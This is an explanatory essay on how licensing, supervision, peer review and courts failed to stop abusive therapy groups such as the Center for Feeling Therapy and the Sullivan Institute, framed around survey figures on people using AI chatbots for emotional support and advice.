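# What abusive therapy groups teach about overseeing AI companions and advisers

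## How therapists are overseen, and what a therapy cult is

Psychotherapy is the treatment of emotional and mental problems through regular conversation with a trained person. In the United States that person may be a psychologist, psychiatrist, clinical social worker, family therapist or counsellor, and each state sets its own rules for who may practise. Therapists hear their clients' private troubles and influence how they live. A few therapists, some of them state-licensed at the time, have used that influence to control clients' lives for years, living off their money and labour, having sex with them or beating them.

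Millions of people now talk to AI chatbots about the kinds of problems people take to therapists, though chatbots have no license to give advice. Some lawmakers want to regulate chatbots with rules modeled on those for therapists. Whether that would help depends in part on how well those rules have worked for therapy and where they have failed.

### The checks on a therapist

The first check on therapists happens before the client books an appointment. Most psychologists need a doctorate and must pass a national examination before a state will license them. Social workers, family therapists and counsellors need a master's degree and must pass their own examinations, and psychiatrists qualify as physicians. Training and examinations are meant to keep out people who do not know the work, but this requires universities and examiners to be willing to fail people and the state to require a licence.

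After their degree, trainee therapists practise under a licensed practitioner, usually for a year or more, before they get a full licence. The supervisor discusses the trainee's cases and can refuse to sign off the hours, so the profession has a chance to catch bad judgement that a written exam would miss. But supervisors depend heavily on the trainee's account of what happened in the room. Supervision also ends when the therapist is licensed, so a therapist in private practice can work for thirty years without a colleague ever sitting in on a session.

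Each of these professions has an ethics code that forbids sex with current clients and warns against dual relationships that could cloud the therapist's judgement or exploit the client. A dual relationship is a second tie to a client, such as being their lover, employer, landlord or business partner. The main reason for the rule is transference, in which a client transfers feelings about important people, such as parents, onto the therapist. In ordinary therapy, the two can discuss those feelings. But a client who feels towards her therapist as she once felt towards her father will find it hard to turn down his job offer, and he may mistake her admiration for a sound opinion of him. Compliance depends first on the therapist. A professional association can expel a member who breaks the code, but the member keeps the licence unless the state also acts.

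Peers may notice what a therapist hides or has stopped noticing. They share offices, refer clients to one another and sometimes treat a colleague's former clients. Under the American Psychological Association's code, a psychologist who learns of a colleague's violation should raise it with the colleague, and should report it if the harm is serious, unless reporting would breach a client's confidence. So if a new client says her last therapist slept with her, her new therapist can usually take no official action without her consent.

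The licensing board is the state body that admits people to a profession and can discipline or remove them. It exists to stop dangerous or incompetent therapists regardless of what their colleagues think, but it has power only over the licence. Boards mostly practise complaint-driven enforcement, which means they act only after someone reports harm.

A client can also sue for malpractice. She has to show that the therapist fell below the standard of care, meaning what a competent member of the profession would do, and that this injured her. A suit compensates the client, and the threat of one gives therapists and their insurers a reason to be careful. But she has to realize the treatment was harmful before the legal time limit runs out, often within a few years, and find a lawyer who thinks the case is worth taking.

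Criminal law covers assault, fraud and child abuse by anyone, and many states have made sex between therapist and client a crime in itself. Enforcement depends on police and prosecutors, who can rarely act without a witness willing to testify.

Training, examination and supervision happen whether or not anyone complains, but they end before the therapist practises alone. After that, almost all oversight depends on someone speaking up, and often only the client knows enough to do so.

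### Therapy cults

A therapy cult is a group in which a therapist's clients become dependent on the therapist for most life decisions and serve the therapist's interests. *Psychotherapy Cults* (Singer, Temerlin and Langone, 1990) uses a similar definition, in which the leader intentionally makes followers "totally or nearly totally dependent" for almost all major decisions and convinces them that he or she has some special talent, gift or knowledge.

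Jane Temerlin, a social worker, and her husband Maurice, a psychologist, published one of the earliest studies of such groups in 1982. They described five teachers of psychotherapy, each of whom had gathered a group of 15 to 75 people that lasted ten to fifteen years. In *Some Hazards of the Therapeutic Relationship*, Temerlin and Temerlin (1986) returned to the five teachers' methods. The teachers made patients their students, employees, lovers, debtors or servants while continuing to treat them. The patients grew more submissive, more confused and less able to run their own lives, although many did not realize it at the time. The couple grouped the techniques by whether they increased dependence, increased isolation, dulled critical thinking or made it hard to end therapy. One technique was to have patients discuss every personal decision with the therapist before making it.

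Part of the evidence was intensive clinical study of 26 former clients. The Temerlins granted that their research had "all of the classic limitations of clinical methods" and that the cases were not typical of the field. But the 26 were therapists themselves, which matters for oversight because the profession relies on therapists to notice misconduct by their peers. They were trained and presumably knew the rule against dual relationships, yet some had stayed in therapy for more than ten years.

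Margaret Singer, a clinical psychologist, later joined Maurice Temerlin and the psychologist Michael Langone in a study of 22 groups across six states. Psychologists, psychiatrists and social workers led 15 of the groups, and people without professional training, including former clerks and convicted felons, led the other seven. The smallest group had 15 members, and the two largest had more than 300 at their peak. Most members were white, were middle-class or better off, and had at least some college education. The study drew on the Center for Feeling Therapy in Los Angeles and the Sullivan Institute in New York, two of the best-documented cases. All but one of the groups still existed when the study appeared.

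In several of these groups, leaders used checks on therapists to their own advantage. A psychiatrist and his wife offered their clinic as a supervision placement for psychology and counselling students. They induced the trainees to move onto their property, get money from their families for therapy, and recruit classmates. A parolee with no credentials got a psychiatrist and a psychologist to "screen" his clients, which made him seem scientific. Legal documents suggest that the two never screened anyone out. He had set up in a state where anyone could legally call themselves a psychotherapist, so he had no licence for a board to revoke.

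"Dr. Tim", as Singer and colleagues call him, was a licensed clinical psychologist when he gathered his following in 1971. He had clients move into his house and charged them for therapy, room and board. He twice moved the group to escape legal charges, including charges of sex with minors. When some followers finally went to the authorities, they learned that he had let his licence and insurance lapse. This meant that he had no licence to lose if they filed a complaint, and no insurer would pay if they sued him.

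The evidence has weaknesses. The authors interviewed as many people as they could from each group, read court papers and internal documents, and listened to any tapes available. They had 37 informants for one group but only one or two for a few others. Some informants had come to Singer or Temerlin for therapy (Temerlin treated 17 of them long-term), and the authors met others through litigation. People who left a group content had little reason to seek such therapy or get involved in a lawsuit. Langone also edited the journal that published the study and directed the American Family Foundation, an organisation critical of cults.

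These cases support the claim that a degree and a licence are not enough to prevent a therapy cult. They don't show how common therapy cults are. The figure of 15 in 22 also doesn't mean that professionals start more of them than amateurs do, because a group with a licensed leader is probably more likely to produce a lawsuit or a board case that brings it to a researcher's attention.

### The dispute over "cult" and "brainwashing"

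Singer was a leading proponent of the theory that cults keep their members through "thought reform", popularly called brainwashing. The theory grew out of studies of political re-education in China and of prisoners in the Korean War. Its supporters believe a group can get similar results without prisons or physical threats by isolating recruits, drawing out their confessions, and treating any doubt as a sign of a personal failing.

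Many scholars of religion rejected both words. Singer, Goldstein and colleagues (1986), in *Report of the APA Task Force on Deceptive and Indirect Techniques*, set out their objections in order to answer them. Sociologists such as David Bromley and Anson Shupe preferred "new religion", which does not condemn a group in advance, and argued that former members' accusations were often "atrocity tales" that served to stigmatise unpopular groups. Two studies had found that ex-members in contact with anti-cult organisations spoke worse of their old groups, which could mean that the contact had influenced their memories. The task force thought it more likely that the people who had suffered most were the ones who sought help. The data fit either explanation, and the same doubt applies to the therapy-cult studies, many of whose informants came through clinics and courts.

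Recruitment figures did not settle the debate over thought reform either. In two studies of one religious movement's introductory workshops, about 10 per cent of recruits became full-time members within a month, and one study found that 5 per cent were still in the movement after two years. The sociologist Eileen Barker took such findings as evidence against thought reform. Singer, Temerlin and Langone answered that no serious researcher had ever claimed it worked on nearly everyone. They added that Billy Graham's evangelical rallies permanently converted fewer than 1 per cent of the non-believers who attended. But that comparison proves little, because a workshop gives recruiters far more time with each person than a rally does.

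The American Psychological Association had set up the task force, which Singer chaired, and one of the association's boards received its report in the autumn of 1986. Thomas (1986) told the task force in *APA Memorandum on Brainwashing 1986* that board members generally thought the report was good. Two outside experts and two board members then reviewed it, and the board rejected it in May 1987. The American Psychological Association's *Memorandum* (1987) states that the report lacked "the scientific rigor and evenhanded critical approach necessary for APA imprimatur". The board added that it did not have enough information to take a position on the issue, so its decision left open whether thought reform exists. Singer and a colleague later sued the association and lost.

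The two outside reviews are more useful here than the verdict. Benjamin Beit-Hallahmi of the University of Haifa wrote that "brainwashing" was not a recognised concept and explained nothing. But he found the part on psychotherapy "on firmer conceptual and moral ground", and suggested that the report might concentrate on abuses by legitimate professionals. Jeffrey Fisher of the University of Connecticut complained that the field had no good, hard data, and pointed out that the kind of dependency the task force called cultic also occurs in psychotherapy and between doctors and patients. He wanted supposed cults judged case by case, as the association judges psychologists accused of breaking its ethics code.

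Oversight of therapists also works case by case, so it can go ahead with the dispute unsettled. When a board hears that a psychologist slept with a client, hit her or took her savings, it has to decide whether he did so. It can do that without deciding whether she belonged to a cult or whether anyone had reformed her thoughts. Nor can he defend having sex with her by saying that she was an adult and agreed, because the profession does not accept a client's consent as an excuse. The theory matters more for explaining why clients took so long to complain, but anyone designing a complaints system can start from the fact of the delay, whether the cause was thought reform, loyalty, shame or fear.

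### Chatbots in the same role

People now take their private troubles to three kinds of AI system and get advice from them. Companion apps, such as Character.AI and Replika, offer a lasting personal relationship with a chatbot character. Some companies sell chatbots specifically for mental health. General assistants such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude handle all sorts of tasks, and many people also ask them what to do about a marriage or a job.

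The best figures for the United States come from a survey of 5,119 adults in February 2026, reported in *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026). It found that 10 per cent of all adults, or a fifth of those who use chatbots, turn to them for emotional support or advice. Four per cent use them for companionship. Among adults under 30, one in five get emotional support from chatbots (Pew Research Center, *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support*).

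Some published figures are larger, mostly because they cover wider categories of use. *The Rise of AI Companions* (Elon University Imagining the Digital Future Center, 2026) found that 27 per cent of adult internet users use AI for social, emotional or personal purposes, but that includes people who chat to amuse themselves. Of that 27 per cent, 38 per cent had asked for advice on personal matters in the past six months, which is about a tenth of adult internet users and close to the other survey's result. In the same group, 39 per cent had told an AI things they would not tell other people. Gawel (2026), in *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support*, reported on a study that counted emotional support, coping advice and other help with mental health together. Nearly a third of adult users of generative AI had used it for such help, as had almost half of the users in severe distress.

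Estimates of how many teenagers use chatbots for mental health differ widely. Gotkine (2026), in *AI Chatbots Often Used by Teens for Mental Health Advice*, put the figure at almost one in five. Dolan (2026), in *Few teens use AI chatbots for mental health support*, described a survey of more than 24,000 students in England in which only 2.7 per cent used chatbots for mental health support, nearly all of them alongside other help. Asking about "advice" probably captures more casual use than asking about "support", but wording alone seems unlikely to explain such a wide gap.

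Companies count conversations, which gives smaller shares than surveys do. Anthropic, which makes Claude, sampled about 639,000 conversations from March and April 2026 and classed roughly 38,000 of them, or 6 per cent, as requests for personal guidance. It counted only those in which people asked what they themselves should do. OpenAI's 2025 count for ChatGPT put 1.9 per cent in a category covering relationships, feelings and personal reflection, according to The Nightly's *ChatGPT’s most searched*. Someone who uses an assistant for work every day and asks it about a divorce twice a year adds very little to these shares, but would answer yes in a survey.

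Neither of the two American surveys named a product sold for mental health, so they don't show how many people use one. Both found that far more people use ChatGPT, a general assistant, than Character.AI, a companion app. Gottfried and colleagues found that 44 per cent of American adults use ChatGPT and 3 per cent use Character.AI. Even among people in the Elon survey who use AI for personal or social purposes, the figures are 83 and 8 per cent. Most personal advice from AI therefore probably comes from general assistants, which their makers do not sell as therapy.

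## The Center for Feeling Therapy, 1971 to 1987

The Center for Feeling Therapy, a psychotherapy practice and commune in Hollywood, opened in 1971 and grew to about 350 residents. Its therapists came to control the residents' work, friendships and sex lives. In November 1980 the members revolted and the Center closed. In September 1987 California revoked the psychology licences of its two leaders, Joseph Hart and Richard "Riggs" Corriere. The case left an unusually full public record because the state held a 94-day hearing at which the therapists answered their accusers under oath.

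### From Janov's institute to a commune

Hart taught psychology at the University of California, Irvine, where Corriere was a graduate student. Both trained at the Primal Institute in Los Angeles under Arthur Janov, the psychologist who invented primal therapy. Janov traced neurosis to buried childhood pain and had patients relive it, often screaming. Hart and Corriere thought patients also needed to change how they lived in the present. In the quarrel that followed, Janov compared the two men to interns correcting a senior surgeon and said they really wanted power, according to the journalist Carol Mithers, who interviewed 48 former members of the Center for *Therapy Gone Mad* (1994). Hart and Corriere left and founded the Center with seven other people, two of whom had certificates in primal therapy.

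The founders agreed to make decisions together and to keep treating one another, so that no single theory or ego would dominate. In principle, this gave them closer oversight than most therapists in private practice get.

Some patients came through Hart's teaching. *A Warning About the Dangers of Self-Involvement*, a 1994 Los Angeles Times column on Mithers's book, tells how her boyfriend took Hart's classes on primal therapy at Irvine and then followed him to Hollywood. Patients rented and bought homes near one another, eventually about 40 houses on ten streets, and about 600 others attended as outpatients. *Insane Therapy*, for which the sociologist Ayella (1998) interviewed 21 former patients, gives a lower figure of 300 residents at the end. Most were college-educated and in their twenties or thirties. The Center also opened clinics in Boston, San Francisco, Montreal, Munich and Hawaii.

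The Center advertised treatment lasting six to twelve months, but some patients stayed for nine years, partly because they could not tell when they had finished. Singer, Goldstein and colleagues (1986) summarised the theory in their task force report, drawing partly on an article by the psychiatrist John Hochman (1984). The therapists taught that most people lived in "reasonable insanity" and could become sane by going "100%" in expression, feeling, activity, clarity and contact. Sanity meant the "full experiencing of feelings", which no patient could measure, so in practice the therapists decided who was getting better.

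The theory also kept changing. The Center moved from primal therapy to an emphasis on present feelings and then to dream analysis, with charts and workbooks for tracking progress. It then introduced "Psychological Fitness", under which patients were supposed to dress expensively, start businesses and work very long hours. Hochman found symptoms in former patients that he attributed to the treatment. He wrote that members of such a group come to see themselves as an elite among unenlightened and even dangerous outsiders.

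### Control of work, sex and pregnancy

The therapists sorted patients into ranked groups, from "Group One" at the top to the "Tombstone Group" at the bottom. Patients moved up or down according to how well they carried out their assignments, which covered what to wear, what to weigh, which job to take, whom to date and how often to have sex. Many worked for low wages in businesses the Center ran, including car repair, construction and plant sales.

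An assignment could serve the therapists' interests while looking like treatment. According to the state's accusation, which Singer and colleagues quoted, one man wanted to quit his job as a mechanic in a Center business and return to college to study music. His therapist told him he wanted to live like a baby, and made him wear nappies, sleep in a cot and eat baby food for eight weeks.

Therapists also hit patients during sessions, supposedly to break down their defences, and directed patients to hit one another. Members called this "sluggo". In nine years no resident had a child, although most of the women were young. Therapists told women who became pregnant that they were too disturbed to be mothers. One woman, who had been trying to conceive for several years, testified that Corriere and Hart persuaded her to have an abortion.

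In the Los Angeles Times' *Licenses of Mental Health Therapists Targeted in Major Malpractice Case* (1986), former patients said that when they tried to leave, therapists told them they were too "crazy" to manage outside. Many had given up their friends, their families and often their jobs. Neighbours called the patients "the Screamers" because they walked around yelling about their feelings. But Mithers, who moved to the neighbourhood and made friends with many patients, had no idea that they were beating and humiliating one another at their group sessions. She thought they were sweet people engaged in a silly pursuit.

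### Who held a licence

Only one of the 13 practitioners whom the state accused was a physician, but the appeals court judge who ruled on part of the patients' lawsuit, Woods (1984), called the defendants "psychiatrists" in *Rains v. Superior Court (Center for Feeling Therapy Psychological Corp.)*. People often describe the Center as a group of licensed therapists who went wrong. The publisher's summary of Ayella's book, for example, mentions "intense sessions led by licensed therapists".

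Corriere had no licence for most of the Center's existence. The Los Angeles Times' *Inquiry Targets Disputed Psychotherapy Methods* (1986) reported that he got one in 1978, seven years after the Center opened, and that most of his colleagues had also started without one. Patients testified that they had signed up for treatment by licensed professionals but received "therapy" from trainees and other patients. Publishers Weekly's review of Mithers's *Therapy Gone Mad* also mentions the Center's reliance on "amateur therapists". Werner Karle, one of the accused psychologists, admitted in a signed statement that unlicensed people had done most of the work.

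Corriere answered the charge of practising without a licence by saying that until 1978 he had worked only as Hart's psychological assistant. California let unlicensed people do limited psychological work in that role if a licensed psychologist supervised them, so one licence could lawfully cover several people.

But the arrangement protects patients only if the supervisor can overrule the assistant. Corriere had founded the Center with Hart, promoted it with him on television and radio, and over the years became its leader. Hart was probably neither able nor willing to correct him as a supervisor corrects a trainee. The state also alleged that the staff allowed and encouraged unlicensed "therapists" lower in the Center's hierarchy to run sessions without any supervision. Some of these were patients whom the Center had assigned to treat other patients.

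Some of the Center's staff had real credentials. Besides the physician, the 13 accused practitioners included five psychologists, a psychological assistant, a psychiatric technician and five marriage, family and child counsellors. But even if all 13 had held licences from the start, they could hardly have given intensive treatment to some 950 residents and outpatients by themselves. Their titles made the whole Center look professional. A patient who looked up Hart would have found a professor of psychology, and would have had little reason to ask about the person who would be treating her.

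### The revolt of 1980

The Center fell apart over money. Patients had raised and donated about a million dollars for a building fund. According to Mithers, they discovered in late 1980 that Corriere had taken it and spent it on the Center's money-losing cattle ranch in Arizona. No patient had ever reached the state of sanity that the therapists promised, but patients could always blame that on their own failings, which couldn't explain the missing money. If the therapists had stolen it, Mithers writes, "they were not the good men they had always claimed to be".

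The Center and its branches closed that November. No licensing board, court or professional association had intervened. More than 100 former patients then complained to the state about fraud, sexual misconduct and abuse, which led the state to investigate.

### What the judge heard

The main hearing began in March 1986 before Robert Neher, an administrative law judge. Five psychologists were defending their licences: Corriere, Hart, Karle, Stephen Gold and Michael Hopper. The other eight practitioners had separate hearings.

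Both sides played a tape of a therapy session Hart led. On it, someone can be heard apparently beating a patient, and Hart threatens to "rip you apart". Hart testified that he was "directly confronting" the man, and that he had poked him with a padded bat and slapped him several times but had not injured him. So the state could show that Hart had threatened and hit the patient without relying on the patient's memory. The main dispute was whether this counted as treatment, which the tape could not settle.

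Karle's statement did more damage to the defence. He acknowledged "patient brutality in a cult setting" and admitted striking, threatening and having sex with patients. He was trying to save his licence and had asked for a one-year suspension with community service, so he had a reason to tell the state what it wanted to hear. But his statement incriminated him as well as his colleagues, and the defence could not dismiss him as a confused patient.

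The state alleged that therapists had routinely taken nude photographs during group therapy and kept them on file, and that this evidence was destroyed when the Center collapsed.

Corriere testified that he and his colleagues had seen how lonely therapy clients were and had built a community where people could depend on one another, much like a small town in the 1950s. The defence argued that troubled young adults had freely chosen to join, and that although the methods were unusual, many people in the 1970s sought unusual methods. Some of the alleged incidents were 12 years old by the time of the hearing. More than 50 former patients had sued the therapists, so some of the complainants stood to gain money.

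The defence lawyer, Thomas Watts, added that only about a dozen people had testified against his clients, out of thousands who had gone through the programme. The *Los Angeles Times* had earlier counted 19. Several patients testified that the therapy had helped them. Two professors of psychiatry and psychology, Albert Marston of the University of Southern California and Perry London of Harvard, also appeared for the defence. They said the conduct the therapists described showed "no extreme departures" from standard practice and would demonstrate "a very good, excellent, practice".

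The state relied partly on the disputed theory of brainwashing. Its final witness, Margaret Singer, had evaluated several former patients. She testified that the therapists had used brainwashing to control them and that the Center was a cult. A few months before the decision, the American Psychological Association had rejected her task force's report, which used the Center as an example.

The defence's expert evidence was weaker than it looked, because the professors were judging the therapists' own version of events. One man testified that Corriere had hit him for half an hour for complaining of boredom. If that was true, the professors' opinion did not cover it. Singer's opinion likewise depended on the patients telling the truth, so the judge still had to decide whom to believe.

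Corriere tried to discredit his accusers by diagnosing them. One man testified that Corriere had tied him up, wrapped him in plastic, blindfolded and gagged him, and left him alone with a recording of his own voice. Corriere said that the man had a "borderline personality with periodic delusional states" and had imagined it. He called the man who described the half-hour beating a depressed alcoholic with schizoid tendencies, and said he had only grabbed him and pushed him from room to room. A therapist accused of abuse has an advantage over most other defendants because he knows the witness's private troubles, and he or a colleague may have made the diagnosis.

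Seeming healthy also made some witnesses harder to believe. The Los Angeles Times observed that they appeared to be intelligent young professionals, not disturbed enough to have stayed for years in such a destructive place. The prosecutor, William Carter, called Singer partly to answer that objection.

Some of Corriere's explanations were damaging even if true. One woman testified that her group therapist had assigned her to have sex every week, and that Corriere became her partner. Corriere acknowledged a sexual relationship with her but said that she was not his patient at the time, and that her individual therapist at his clinic had given him permission to date her. That therapist had initially diagnosed her with a dissociative disorder and a personality disorder. Several years after the relationship ended, she joined a therapy group that Corriere led.

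The satisfied patients do not contradict the complaints as much as the defence suggested, because therapists could have helped some people and beaten others, or done both to the same person. Some of the former patients Mithers interviewed still saw their years at the Center as positive, while others were bitter and a few had never recovered. The silence of other former patients does not prove much either. Many wanted to put the past behind them and protect their identities, according to Whitsett's *Book Review* (1994), a former member's review of Mithers's book. More than 100 complaints is also a lot for a practice of that size.

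### What he found

Neher believed the patients. He concluded that the man's account of being bound and gagged was true, and that Corriere's claim of a hallucination was "a recently concocted alibi". He accepted that the Center had practised some legitimate psychotherapy, but found that the therapists had preyed on "young and credulous persons" and had set up the Center so that they could "solicit money, sex or free labor from patients". He wrote that no patient who testified could have anticipated or consented to what happened there.

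Neher wrote of the Center, "By any definition it was a cult," but the case did not depend on that word or on Singer's theory of brainwashing. The Los Angeles Times' *Psychologists in ‘Feeling Therapy’ Lose Licenses* (1987) reports that the state's Psychology Examining Committee acted against Corriere and Hart for gross negligence, incompetence, patient abuse, false advertising, and aiding and abetting the unlicensed practice of psychology. The committee also found Corriere guilty of fraud and of misrepresenting his qualifications.

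The later books mostly support the judge's account, though they also have gaps. Mithers used tapes, personal notebooks and court records as well as interviews, but none of the Center's therapists would talk to her. Whitsett judged her description of the Center accurate but noted that it left out older patients with established lives who came for help during a crisis or after a loss. Mithers's 48 interviews and Ayella's 21 cannot show how common each kind of abuse was, but they make it unlikely that a few deluded witnesses invented the abuse.

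### Where each check failed

The university where both men had taught gave them standing and access to students, but it did not restrain what they did in Hollywood. Janov's institute knew them better and disowned them. Outsiders had little reason to take that as a warning, since Janov was a competitor whose theory the two men had rejected.

The therapists benefited for years from a good reputation outside the group. Carl Rogers, one of the most respected figures in psychology, praised *Going Sane*, the founders' book about their method. The cover of the 1975 paperback carried his description of "a group of very honest young therapists". He also liked the "mutuality of relationship" in their work. Corriere had bound and gagged a patient in early 1974, so the abuse had already started when that edition came out. Rogers was praising the therapists' own account of their work, but readers of the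 cover could not have known that.

Peer oversight failed inside the Center. The founders treated one another, as they had planned, but they also ran a business together and lived nearby. By the time several of them were hitting patients, a therapist who reported a colleague would have risked exposing himself. Karle spoke about what they had done only when he was about to lose his licence. A colleague with no stake in the Center might have spoken sooner, but the arrangement did not include one.

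The licensing system failed at first because it had no complaints to act on. Most of the people who knew about the beatings were therapists who took part or patients who had learned to see them as treatment. When complaints finally came, the authorities were slow to believe them, and the severity of the abuse made them sound less plausible. Carter blamed the delay partly on the Board of Medical Quality Assurance, which licensed health professionals and was initially sceptical of such bizarre allegations.

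The state did not file formal accusations until about 1983, nearly three years after the Center closed, and hearings began in late summer 1985. Carter blamed the delay partly on stalling by the defence, the difficulty of tracing witnesses, and the size of the case, which involved 150 witnesses and nearly 4,000 pages of documents. Four licensing agencies had to act because the practitioners belonged to different professions. Most of the therapists could keep practising in the meantime.

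Lawsuits produced results sooner but were no easier for the patients. The therapists countersued for libel, slander and emotional distress, and argued that patients could not sue for battery over blows they had agreed to receive. A trial court threw out the battery claim, and the patients appealed.

Woods ruled in the patients' favour in 1984. Under the usual rule, a doctor who does exactly what a patient agreed to has not committed battery, even if the treatment goes badly. But the patients said they had agreed to be hit because the therapists told them it would cure them, when the real aim was to punish them and make them obedient. The court held that if this was true, their consent did not count, because the deceit concerned the "essential character of the act itself". The patients would still have to prove at trial what the therapists' purpose had been.

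About 24 patients settled for between $2,500 and $200,000 each, and another 31 reached a joint settlement in January 1986. Its terms were sealed, but people close to the case estimated the total at about $6 million, or roughly $190,000 per person before legal fees. Insurers paid, so the settlements may not have cost the therapists much. Sealing the terms also limited what future clients could learn from the case. Prosecutors never brought criminal charges against the therapists.

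The licence revocations were the last step and came almost seven years after the Center closed. According to the Los Angeles Times, 12 therapists had lost or surrendered their licences, but that total seems to include Hopper, who received five years' probation. An administrative law judge had also recommended probation for the Center's physician, Lee Woldenberg, on condition that he work only as a radiologist, which would have kept him away from psychotherapy patients. Karle died before the decision.

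Corriere and Hart continued to advise people for a living after losing their psychology licences. Corriere was working in Aspen and New York as a "personal coach" and "counselor", an early example of a therapist continuing to work under a different title. Hart was director of counselling at California State Polytechnic University, Pomona, and said that losing his licence would not affect his job.

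## The Sullivan Institute in New York, 1957 to 1991

The Sullivan Institute for Research in Psychoanalysis was a therapy practice on Manhattan's Upper West Side whose therapists came to control the lives of several hundred patients. Jane Pearce, a psychiatrist, and her husband Saul Newton founded it in 1957. Newton never had a degree qualifying him as a therapist. The group around the institute lasted until 1991, almost four times as long as the Center for Feeling Therapy. It attracted wide public attention only in the mid-1980s, when members and former members fought over custody of their children. The fullest account is *The Sullivanians* (2023) by the journalist Alexander Stille, who interviewed former members and, according to The New Republic, took much of his material from court transcripts.

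### Pearce, Newton and their patients

Pearce trained as an analyst at New York's White Institute under Harry Stack Sullivan, a psychiatrist who paid less attention than Freud to conflicts inside the mind and more to patients' relationships with other people. Sullivan valued same-sex friendship, which he called "chumship". Newton worked in the institute's bursar's office. After Sullivan died in 1949, the couple decided he had been too timid. He had described how parents and society press people to conform, but he still aimed to help patients adjust. According to a review of Stille's book in the London Review of Books, Pearce and Newton wanted patients to rebel, above all against the nuclear family.

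Pearce made the new institute respectable. She had a medical degree, a famous teacher and a busy practice, and her patients followed her. Clement Greenberg, New York's leading art critic, saw a Sullivanian therapist named Ralph Klein and steered artists, including Jackson Pollock, to the institute. One sculptor recalled that artists felt pressure to sign up and that those who did got access to Greenberg. Newcomers had all these reasons to trust the institute, but could learn nothing from them about Newton's training.

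Estimates of the group's size vary. The Nation's *A New York Cult That Promised the End of the Nuclear Family* gives 600 patients, 350 of whom lived in group flats, while The New Republic puts peak membership at around 300.

### How therapists took over members' lives

Therapists first encouraged patients to share flats with other patients of the same sex. Flatmates supplied a newcomer with friends, parties and lovers, but they also informed on one another. A member who saw someone spend more than one or two nights a week with the same lover reported this "focus" to her own therapist. That therapist told the offender's therapist, who pressed the offender to end it.

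Therapists also took over decisions about work. Elizabeth Hardwick offered one patient, Penelope Barrett, a low-paid but coveted job at the *New York Review of Books*. Barrett turned it down after her therapist told her that, if she took it, she would no longer be able to afford therapy and would end up on the street as a "drug-addicted prostitute".

Pearce and Newton taught that parents, especially mothers, were the main cause of their children's troubles. Therapists had patients write letters breaking with their families, and Pearce watched from her office window to make sure one woman posted hers. After the break, members could contact relatives only to ask for money. Parents in the group had to send children as young as three to boarding school, and therapists told some parents they were too dangerous to see their children even in the holidays.

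Newton and his colleagues promoted favoured patients to therapist, including some without college degrees. Joan Harvey, a former soap opera actress who became Newton's fifth wife, taught trainees to encourage dependence, telling them, "You are their link to life." Trainees also learned to warn patients that anyone who left therapy would go mad, die or end up in prison. *North Korea on the Hudson* (Mandl, 2023) points out that the trainees depended on the group too, because a therapist without formal training would struggle to earn a living outside it.

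Junior therapists at the institute told their supervisors what patients had said, as they would in ordinary training, but the supervisors used supervision to pass down the leaders' orders. A patient who told her therapist she had doubts about Newton was in effect telling Newton. He demanded sex from patients and from the women therapists he supervised. People who grew up in the group later said that he and Klein had molested girls as young as 11.

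### The "not-me experience"

Sullivan had used the term "not-me" for experiences so frightening that a child shuts them out of its sense of self. The Sullivanians turned this idea into a rule that patients should embrace whatever made them uncomfortable, because discomfort showed that they were growing.

Part of this doctrine is reasonable. A shy person may have to go to parties she dreads, and many kinds of therapy hurt before they help. But a patient also needs some way to tell useful discomfort from harm, and the doctrine removed it. She would follow an instruction she was happy with, and disgust was treated as a further reason to obey, so no reaction she had could count as evidence that the therapist was wrong.

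Complaints usually start with a feeling that something is wrong. Newton used the doctrine to get oral sex from patients, and a woman who felt revulsion had already learned to see it as her own limitation. The same reasoning applied to the grief of cutting off a parent. Sullivanian patients could take their unhappiness as a sign that treatment was working, whereas patients at the Center for Feeling Therapy could blame themselves when treatment failed to make them happy.

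The doctrine did not persuade everyone, and the leaders also relied on threats. Michael Cohen, a young patient, resisted when Harvey told him to sleep with Helen Moses, Newton's sixth wife. Newton screamed at him and threatened to expel him, and Cohen gave in. He later called it rape. Cohen had been in the group for less than a year at the time, but he went on to become a believer and a therapist, and stayed for more than a decade.

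### Why it lasted so long

For many members the early years were happy. The novelist Richard Price told Stille that it was as if "somebody opened the gates of heaven". The group offered gay and lesbian members an acceptance that was rare elsewhere at the time. Mandl argues that it turned abusive so gradually that members never had an obvious point at which to leave. Price left after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, when Newton ordered some 250 members to Florida and the group became more militarised.

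Some former members still valued the experience. Janie Paul wrote to the London Review of Books to object that its reviewer had made her sound feeble. She said that many former members had gone on to accomplished lives and had gained from living communally, "despite the horrors of the leadership". Eric Grunin, who spent 12 years in the group, has only good memories of it and says in *Inside the Rise & Fall Of A 1970s Upper West Side Cult* (Offenhartz, 2016) that most others feel the same. Nobody has surveyed them, so he could be right. But as at the Center for Feeling Therapy, some members' good years do not disprove others' accounts of rape and beatings.

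By the 1980s, members who left lost their homes, friends and therapists at once, and sometimes their children. Some had been there for 20 years and could not face having wasted those years. Newton also used force. When Cohen left in 1985, two members, one of them Newton's son, dangled him over the subway tracks and threatened to kill him. Cohen later testified about it in court, but nobody was prosecuted.

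Living in Manhattan exposed members to less outside scrutiny than one might expect. They worked as doctors, lawyers and programmers, but their colleagues knew nothing about their lives outside work. Therapists had told them to cut off the relatives most likely to ask questions. Police made three arrests in 1978 after members seized a theatre in the East Village, but they could treat the seizure as a dispute over a building without asking who was running the members' lives.

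A custody case gave a court a closer look at the institute some years before the scandal broke. Deedee Agee, daughter of the writer James Agee, had sent her five-year-old son to boarding school on her therapist's advice. Her estranged husband, who was not a member, took the boy home. Agee and three other members drove upstate on Newton's orders and seized the boy. The husband sued for custody and won, and the judge remarked that Agee spent more time with her therapist than with her son. The judgment got one child out but did not restrict the institute. The judge had to choose between two parents and had no other Sullivanian family to compare them with.

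### What New York law required

New York never required a licence to practise as a psychotherapist or psychoanalyst while the institute existed. The American Mental Health Foundation's *Licensure as Psychoanalyst in New York State* lists psychiatrists, psychologists and social workers as the main groups that the state licensed or certified under the old rules. The law on psychologists restricted who could use that title. In *Nat. Psycho. Assn. v. Univ. of State of NY* (1960), the state's highest court upheld the law against a challenge from a psychoanalytic association. One judge agreed, assuming that the law affected only the use of the word "psychologist" by people offering services.

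Newton could therefore apparently call himself a psychoanalyst and charge for sessions without breaking any licensing law, as long as he did not claim to be a psychologist or a doctor. Unlike Corriere in California, he did not need a licensed supervisor.

The state closed the gap long after his death. In December 2002 Governor George Pataki signed a law that made psychoanalysis a separate licensed profession. According to Appel in *NY State Licensing Bill*, an article for an association of psychoanalysts, some of its members had come from teaching, science or the arts and had no licence of any kind. The New York State Education Department says that since 1 January 2006, only people with a licence, a limited permit or a legal exemption have been allowed to practise as psychoanalysts or mental health counsellors.

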